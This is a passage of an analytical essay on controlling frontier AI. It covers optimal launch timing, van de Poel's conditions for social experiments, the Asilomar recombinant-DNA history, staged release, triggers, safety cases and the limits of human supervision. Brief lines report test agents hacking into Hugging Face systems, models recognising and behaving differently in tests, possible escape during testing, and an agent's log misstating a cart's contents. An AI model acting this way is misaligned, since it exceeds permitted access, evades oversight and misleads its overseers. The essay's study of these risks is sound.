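Jones's caution depends on the benefit being wealth, which matters less the more of it people have. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, reports that Jones would tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced death rates, because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption. Bostrom builds on this point and compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

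He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never launching, a launch with probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

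A risky launch can be better than never launching and still be worse than waiting, because waiting may improve the odds. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, while people continue to die of other causes. A simplified version of his calculation, which leaves out the small value of the years before launch, shows the trade-off. Let m be the yearly rate at which people die (1/40, or 0.025), P the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and k the rate at which research reduces P. Waiting is better as long as kP is greater than m(1 − P), so the best time to launch is when P has fallen to m/(m + k). If P starts at 50%, the results are as follows.

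| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Risk of killing everyone at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller calculations. The longest delays occur when research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting is pointless if research is very slow and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. Most of these delays are still less than ten years.

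Bostrom then supposes that research becomes much more productive once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, because they can study the real system instead of guessing about it. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. This combines features of the two adoption models, because researchers need the actual technology to learn, as Gans assumes, but don't need to release it. But there would be little reason to hurry toward AGI if a finished system could escape during testing or if competition forced an early launch. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

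Bostrom's most consequential assumption is that only people alive now count, and for them an early death and the extinction of humanity are much the same. Someone who also cares about future generations would mostly disregard ordinary deaths, which don't end humanity, and would compare the risk of a launch with other threats to the species. If those threats amount to 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the launch risk each year, the same formula gives a wait of about 38 years instead of nine, and a launch risk of 1% instead of 19%. In a forum post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set this perspective aside and that judging the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors.

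Treatments for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would also lengthen the wait, because people alive today would lose much less by waiting. A strong preference for the near future would have the same effect if life after the launch were longer but not much better. The best wait would also differ from person to person, since someone who is old or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old.

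Bostrom's most useful result for the argument about control doesn't depend on his view of future people. When he includes safety tests that a dangerous system tends to fail, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule under which developers launch sooner after repeated passes and keep working after failures. He notes that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision in response to the results. The company that released its product regardless of the trial results had the same information as its more careful rival, but ended up 15 units worse off.

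## How can a technology be tried out so that it can still be changed or stopped?

A contained trial is worth running only if people set it up so that they can learn from it and act on what they learn. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, drew up conditions for such trials. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have used it so little that they can't easily judge its benefits and dangers from experience. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in some respects and experimental in others. For example, engineers have learned a lot about nuclear reactors from fifty years of running them, but very little about storing the waste for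 10,000 years.

Some effects of an experimental technology appear only once people use it, so introducing it amounts to a social experiment. Van de Poel wants people to run this experiment deliberately, by introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and using what they learn to change it.

### Why he prefers small steps to prediction

Most attempts to escape the Collingridge dilemma try to improve forecasts, so that engineers can design out the harm while a technology is still easy to change. Van de Poel thinks forecasting is worthwhile but limited, because surprises remain however hard people try and because forecasters are drawn to thrilling but very unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, later admitted that it was not very likely and that other concerns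 about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

He takes the alternative from four thinkers. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended piecemeal social engineering over revolutionary change. In the piecemeal approach, people try a reform in a limited part of society and learn from their errors. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that people can't process enough information to plan comprehensively, so they usually do best to "muddle through" in small steps. Collingridge applied this to technology and traced several costly technical failures to a lack of flexibility and trial-and-error learning. Aaron Wildavsky, who studied risk, added that efforts to prevent foreseen dangers often use up resilience, his term for the capacity to cope with unforeseen ones.

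Introducing a technology in small steps reveals a large danger only if it first causes visible harm on a small scale. A limited trial of CFCs in the 1930s would have revealed no harm, because the damage to the ozone layer depended on the total quantity released. Trial and error also fails when the first error is fatal, as Taleb and colleagues argued in discussing ruin. Gradual introduction therefore can't replace prediction for the most serious threats. Van de Poel partly allows for this by asking people to exhaust laboratory and field tests before they bring a technology into society.

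### The sixteen conditions

Medicine has long had rules for experiments on people, so van de Poel began there. He sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule under four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice. He then rewrote the requirements to apply to technologies.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
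| Avoiding harm | 1. There is no other reasonable way left to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Someone monitors the data and the risks, with due regard for privacy. 3. Those in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. 4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. 6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in. 7. The experiment does not undermine resilience. |
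| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. 9. It is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The people affected are informed. 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment. 12. The people affected can influence it. 13. They can withdraw from it. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, receive extra protection or gain particularly from the technology. 15. The distribution of dangers and benefits is fair. 16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation. |

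Lock-in occurs when people rely on a technology so widely that changing or removing it is very difficult. Three of the conditions come directly from the case for small steps: deliberate scaling from Popper, flexibility from Collingridge and resilience from Wildavsky.

Van de Poel's benefit condition is weak. Medical codes require the benefits to justify the risks, but he asks only for a reasonable expectation of some benefit, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to weigh the two. His reason is sound, but a product with trivial benefits and a plausible chance of disaster could satisfy this condition, so the other conditions would have to rule it out.

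Van de Poel describes the conditions as duties that hold unless stronger moral reasons override them, and he doesn't want them used as a checklist. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a blog post on his proposal, asks how this would work in practice, since he doesn't say which conditions are essential and which can be set aside for the sake of progress. Its main example is the iPhone, which reached the market without anything like the decade of trials expected of a new cancer drug. Applying the conditions to digital products would require a large cultural and political shift, because governments have mostly left such decisions to the market.

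### Why individual consent does not transfer from medicine

A patient asked to join a drug trial can learn what the doctors know, weigh the danger to herself and refuse. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, whose 1983 textbook described engineering as social experimentation, proposed the same rule of informed consent for new technologies. Van de Poel finds three obstacles to applying it.

It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could all be asked for consent, any one of them could veto the technology, however much everyone else stood to gain. This problem hardly arises in medicine, where the danger usually falls on the person who agrees to it. The same is true of some technologies, such as sunscreen containing nanoparticles, but a nuclear meltdown endangers a whole region, including people who voted against the plant. The information a reasonable person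 would want before agreeing may also not exist yet.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure. But if the group must be unanimous, each member again has a veto, and if a majority is enough, the group's decision is no longer informed consent. Van de Poel accepts that a majority decision is not informed consent and calls it collective approval. Because majorities can sacrifice minorities, he adds the right to influence the experiment, the right to withdraw and the three conditions of justice.

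### Recombinant DNA, from pause to routine

Biologists ran an experiment of this kind in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. They cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, insert a gene from another organism, and return the loop to a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides.

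In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Its teacher, Robert Pollack, objected that such bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later, other researchers showed that bacteria could carry and express animal genes, and many laboratories could then do the kind of experiment she had planned.

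In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee. The NIH did so that October, according to a chronology by the National Academies. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the pause, although many scientists disliked it.

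About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could determine the danger "without taking a minimum of risk". The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommends that most of the work go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. Some barriers were physical, such as air locks and safety cabinets, and others were biological, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Standards would be stricter at first and change as knowledge grew. The participants ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including any with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, and called for "continuing reassessment" through annual meetings.

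The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, and three levels of biological containment. Each type of experiment required a particular combination of the two. At the middle biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. At the highest, researchers also had to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains.

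The guidelines soon proved hard to change. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months but remained practically frozen for 30 months. The National Library of Medicine mentions a provision for amending them, but Fredrickson's more precise account is that the NIH announced it would revise them frequently and laid down no procedure for doing so. In June 1977 a workshop of experts agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Looser rules came into force a year and a half later, in January 1979, after two public hearings, 170 written comments and a long legal review.

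The new rules lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest altogether. They also included a procedure for revising the rules, which Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Anyone could propose a change. The NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee met, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and a named official made the final decision. Over the following years the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months.

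Three decades after the pause, Berg wrote that scientists had performed hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the original fears "greatly overstated". This safety record is better evidence of a false alarm than the lack of disruption from the millennium bug, because no harm appeared even as the NIH relaxed its precautions step by step. The pause itself was a modest precaution, lasting about seven months and covering only certain experiments. Much more of the burden came from the thirty months in which the NIH had the evidence to loosen the rules, or was gathering it, but had no quick way to act on it.

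### What made control possible, and what the biologists left out

The scientists had several advantages. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the work and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Researchers were used to guidance from its committees. Weakened bacteria let them study the hazard with little exposure to it. Berg says that the people doing the research gave the warning themselves, against their own interests, and that they reached agreement before opposition became entrenched. He doubts that the method would work in disputes where money or deeply held values are at stake.

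Commercial interests were already present. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, four months after the inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, signed the letter calling for the pause. Yi reports that Berg knew about the application, but few of the scientists at Asilomar did. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Competition to clone insulin put pressure on the NIH rules within a year of their publication. In 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach but kept working with the resulting bacteria before eventually destroying them.

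The organisers also narrowed the agenda. At the opening session one of them, David Baltimore, excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the technique. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would benefit and who would bear the risks, but did not. Berg answers that these matters were still far off and that the danger to health could not wait. That was a reasonable priority for a meeting of three and a half days, but it meant that scientists alone had decided what the public debate would be about.

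Private companies were another gap, because the NIH guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 the NIH created a voluntary compliance scheme for companies.

In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a review board of residents studied them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of its members had known anything about the subject. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. This is a single case, but it is evidence against the assumption that laypeople can't judge a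 technical danger or will always forbid what they don't understand.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers can learn much by testing their models before release, as van de Poel's first condition requires. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 86% agreed that assessments before release would be effective, and between 62% and 87% said the same of outside audits. These are opinions, and the experts were asked to assume that the measures were legally required and well executed. Fewer than one in ten of the experts worked in industry. Tests before release also cannot show what will happen when millions of people use a model.

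Training and internal testing can also cause harm, so the experiment begins before release. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, described how agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. A developer may also use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and thieves could copy it during that time. The biologists at Asilomar knew that their laboratories were part of the experiment and put the barriers there.

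Containment is harder for AI than it was for bacteria. Researchers could disable a strain's ability to survive in the wild because their work didn't require it. Developers can similarly remove a model's knowledge of how to build a pathogen, or prevent it from browsing the web or setting its own goals, and the survey by Uuk and colleagues includes both kinds of measure. But customers pay for models that can work for hours without supervision, and that ability also makes a loss of control more likely. A weakened model would be safer to study, but researchers would learn less from it about the full one.

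The expectation of social benefit is easy to satisfy. Responsibility is less clear, because one company trains the model, others build products on it, and their customers decide how to use those products. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "provider" for both the original developer and a company that puts the model into a product. When an AI agent does damage, each party may have expected another to be watching. AI also has no single funder like the NIH that can cut off those who break the rules.

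### Staged release, published weights and lock-in

Staged release is the usual way to meet the condition of deliberate scaling. A developer gives access to a few users for a few purposes and allows more of both as monitoring makes it more confident. An early example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it published a small version at first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model that November.

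OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but it couldn't reverse the release because it had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't monitor, repair or switch off those copies. Developers now usually keep their most capable models on their own computers, and customers send requests to them and receive answers. This hosted access lets a developer record misuse, add a safeguard for everyone in an afternoon or withdraw the model completely. However, the developer can't undo what the model has already done, such as writing code that customers have installed.

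OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations received access on 3 September, with paying subscribers to follow "over the coming days", and the company kept tighter limits on the model's hacking abilities. A few days is long enough to notice that users have found a way around a safeguard, but far too short to show whether programmers are losing skills they will need when the model fails. If the stages are shorter than the time a harm takes to appear, they limit how many people are exposed at first but reveal nothing about that harm.

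The choice between hosting and publishing resembles the decision about the canyon. A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it can't go back to hosting alone once it has published them. Hosting therefore has option value, and Uuk and colleagues define staged release to include a hosted stage before any weights are published. Publication, however, lets outside researchers examine the model fully, and its users don't depend on one company that might raise its prices or close. These benefits are strongest for models whose dangers people already understand and weakest for frontier models.

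Lock-in can make even a hosted model hard to withdraw. Suppose hospitals have used one for three years to schedule operations and have dismissed the staff who used to do it. The developer could still switch the model off in a minute, but both it and a regulator would hesitate because patients would suffer. Hospitals could keep withdrawal practical by keeping a second supplier, retaining some trained schedulers and practising a day without the system each year. These measures would also help meet van de Poel's condition about resilience.

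### People who never agreed to take part

Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the conditions on autonomy. Developers publish test results, so interested people can inform themselves, but hardly anyone had a say before these products were released. Approval by a legitimate public body depends on the law, which differs from place to place. Individuals can decline to use a chatbot, but doing so does not withdraw them from the experiment. A translator who avoids AI still competes with people who use it, and a hospital that never bought an AI product can still be attacked by one.

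People who can't withdraw from the experiment have the strongest claim to the conditions of justice, but a developer can meet these only in part. It can restrict access for children or test whether a model works badly for speakers of small languages, but it can't ensure that the people who lose work are the ones who gain from cheaper services. Victims can be compensated for many losses if they can show what caused them. Compensation is impossible after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or be paid, so containment is the only condition that helps with harm of that kind.

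Developers who fail several conditions may still be able to continue, because van de Poel allows stronger reasons to override the conditions. But they then need to consider what would make up for the failures. Where people can't consent or leave, those running the experiment owe them better monitoring and a more reliable way to stop it. A review board like the one in Cambridge could give some of them a voice at little cost.

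### Fixing the triggers in advance

Reassessing a technology requires current information about it. Gipiškis and colleagues describe safety engineering as a cycle that should continue after a product reaches the market. For AI, it is useful to monitor what the newest models can do, how people use them, how often safeguards fail, and how badly users would cope without the models. Incidents and near misses are especially informative. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, reporting them and sharing security information had the most agreement of any measure across the various risks, from 70% to 91%.

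The NIH had new evidence in 1977 and still needed a year and a half to act on it. An if-then commitment is meant to avoid such delays by settling the response before the evidence arrives. A developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through the main steps of making a biological weapon, nobody outside the company will have access until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards. It is better to set the standard early, because by the time a model is finished, the company has spent a lot on it and has a strong incentive to find the results reassuring. Between 51% and 78% of the surveyed experts thought it would be effective to have a third party set such limits and to halt development or release when a model crosses them.

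There should also be triggers for loosening restrictions. A developer might extend access to the next group of users if six months pass without a serious incident and independent testers have not defeated the safeguards. Without such a rule, a precaution can outlast the danger, as the containment of harmless bacteria did, and developers have less reason to accept it. One credible warning can be enough to tighten restrictions, but loosening them should require a longer safety record, because loosening by mistake may do permanent harm, while tightening by mistake usually causes only delay.

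A trigger works only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. Models are getting better at recognising tests, as Bengio and colleagues found, and may perform differently in them. Commitments should therefore specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. If a developer must stop unless a test rules out the danger, it has a reason to pay for a better test.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It places the burden of proof on the developer. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out a long cyberattack alone, that monitoring software would notice an attempt, and that staff could then shut the model down in time. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately and see what would follow if it were false. The argument goes out of date because users find new ways to get more from the same model, and the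 next model may be able to do what this one could not. A safety case should therefore have an expiry date, after which permission lapses unless the developer renews the argument.

### How often should people review?

The right interval depends on the speed of change. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80% of the time.

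If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows over a review interval of T months by a factor of

2^(T/d)

If d is 4, the newest models at each yearly review can do tasks eight times (2³) as long as the newest models could at the previous review. The next table adds a slower rate, roughly METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025.

| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
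|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 30 months | 181 times | 20 times |

Revising the rules every three months, as the NIH later did, would keep pace fairly well. A thirty-month freeze like the one after 1976 would leave them far behind at either rate. But a model may become much better at long accounting tasks without becoming any more harmful, so an eightfold longer horizon does not mean eight times the danger. The eightfold increase shows how out of date the evidence is, and a review then has to establish whether the change matters.

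The same arithmetic gives an expiry date. Suppose a developer's safeguards are adequate for models with a horizon of up to L hours, and its current model has a horizon of h hours. At a steady pace, its models will outgrow the safeguards after

d × log₂(L/h) months

If L is 16, h is 2 and d is 4, the time available is 4 × 3, or 12 months. But the tests may have understated the horizon by half, in which case h could be 4, which leaves eight months. If installing better safeguards takes three months, the developer has to begin its review within five. Uncertain measurements and slow decisions both shorten the time available, so a developer that wants longer approvals can get them by testing more accurately or preparing the next safeguards early.

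Time horizons have become harder to measure accurately for the most capable models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements beyond that length. For this model, h is therefore at least 16, with no known upper limit. Safeguards that are adequate only up to 16 hours have already expired, because log₂(16/16) is zero. Safeguards adequate up to 64 hours would last at most eight months, and these tests couldn't show how much sooner they would fail.

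## Does human supervision keep an AI system under control?

A developer who expects staff to shut a model down in time is relying on human supervision, which is control at the operator's level. Supervisors can approve each action before the system takes it, watch the system and step in when something goes wrong, or review the work afterwards. Magentic-UI, a research tool in which an AI agent browses the web for a user, allows all three. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues explain in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that the user has to approve irreversible actions, can take over the browser at any point, and gets a summary with the final answer.

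| Form of supervision | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A step that looks wrong before it happens, such as a payment to the wrong company | People approve by habit when nearly every request is harmless, and harmless-looking steps can add up to harm |
| Watching, with power to intervene | Trouble that builds up over several steps | Attention drifts, or the harm is complete before the watcher understands it |
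| Reviewing afterwards | Patterns that no single decision reveals, such as discrimination in hiring | It comes too late for irreversible harm |

Review also fails when it depends on a complaint. Many laws let people ask a human to reconsider an automated decision. Green (2021) objects in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this leaves it to people already harmed by the decision to request a review, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so.

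### Bainbridge's ironies

Supervision can get harder as machines get better. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can, which leaves the hardest interventions to human operators. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. But their skill has faded because they have spent their shifts watching the plant instead of running it. When they make a correction and the readings swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the correction.

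The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time for that.

Watching the system is no easier. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

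Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than people, and then ask a person to supervise it. She called this "an impossible task". The operator can't check the decisions one by one and can only ask whether they seem acceptable, using the same judgment that the company thought inadequate.

She recommended regular practice, either at the controls or on a simulator, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure would unfold within seconds, human supervision is not enough and a reliable automatic response is necessary. If engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.

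Supervising an AI agent is easier than supervising a chemical plant or an aircraft in one respect and harder in another. People can usually pause an agent for an hour while it is writing software without much disruption, but nobody can pause an aircraft in flight, so having to take over suddenly is less of a problem with agents. But a plant operator can compare a temperature with its target, and a legal memo or a thousand lines of code often has no such target. The problem of lost skills applies directly to AI. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. One regular user of AI, interviewed for a 2026 study of coding agents, said that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

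People also tend to defer to automated systems and check their output less carefully, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A pharmacist makes an omission error if she overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning. She makes a commission error if she follows the software's advice on a dose even though the patient's chart contradicts it. Green reports that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

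### Rules that require a human

Governments have nevertheless relied heavily on supervision. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on the public use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

He found that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having somebody rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and they often don't. Police officers in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial. The rules on meaningful involvement tend to call for explanations of the algorithm's output,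 but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

Green also argues that a human supervisor makes a bad system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. After a false match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

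Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use in writing, show evidence that the planned supervision works, and win public approval. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a person can control the system. His evidence comes mostly from tools that predict a single number or match a face. It applies to frontier AI to the extent that supervisors work under similar conditions, where the machine is usually more accurate than they are and they get little feedback on their decisions. Those conditions are common, but someone would still have to measure how well people supervise the newer systems.

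### Professionals and a biased adviser

European law expects human overseers to help filter out discrimination by AI systems, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would do so. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

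About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third got grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got grades from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both systems equally often, so the warning made no measurable difference. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

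The generic system still influenced the outcome. Participants without AI favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, and the generic one turned it into discrimination against women. Supervisors can therefore reject many of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because they don't reject the right ones. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Centre's summary of the research, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

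The AI in this experiment was a simple statistical model trained on 528 people, and only a few euros were at stake. A frontier model can produce arguments for its recommendation and respond to objections, which might make people follow the recommendation more or question it more. Researchers would have to repeat the test with such a model in real hiring to find out. The case for monitoring outcomes depends less on the type of AI, because discrimination that nobody can see in a single choice between two people shows up in the statistics of several hundred choices.

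### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

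People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments in the collection shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

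Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new studies automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its latest results, which cover 420 papers on generative AI and show much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The second figure is less certain, since only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the earlier and newer results are similar even though they come from almost entirely separate sets of studies.

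These averages don't settle whether a dangerous system needs a supervisor. Suppose an AI that handles 1,000 hospital prescriptions makes 50 minor errors and one fatal one. With a pharmacist checking, there are 80 minor errors and no fatal ones. An experiment that counts errors would show worse results with the pharmacist, but any hospital would keep her because she prevented the death. For the findings to apply to the control of frontier AI, the experiments would need to include rare and severe errors, and supervisors whose job is to stop the system, not to improve its work. The existing evidence is still a reason for concern, because as models overtake people at more tasks, more supervisors will be in the position of those who judged the hotel reviews.

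### People supervising AI agents

Studies of AI agents bear more directly on this question. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once with the agent Magentic-UI. The person and the agent together got the task wrong in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and ten of twelve at calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent's log also contained errors. It once listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed it.

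The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old display that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

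A larger experiment measured how often people catch unflagged faults. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

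Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking supervisors how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. Time on the task was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience of using AI agents did not help.

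A visible failure seems to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught one of eleven. Those eleven tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Feedback may have helped, but everyone received it, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

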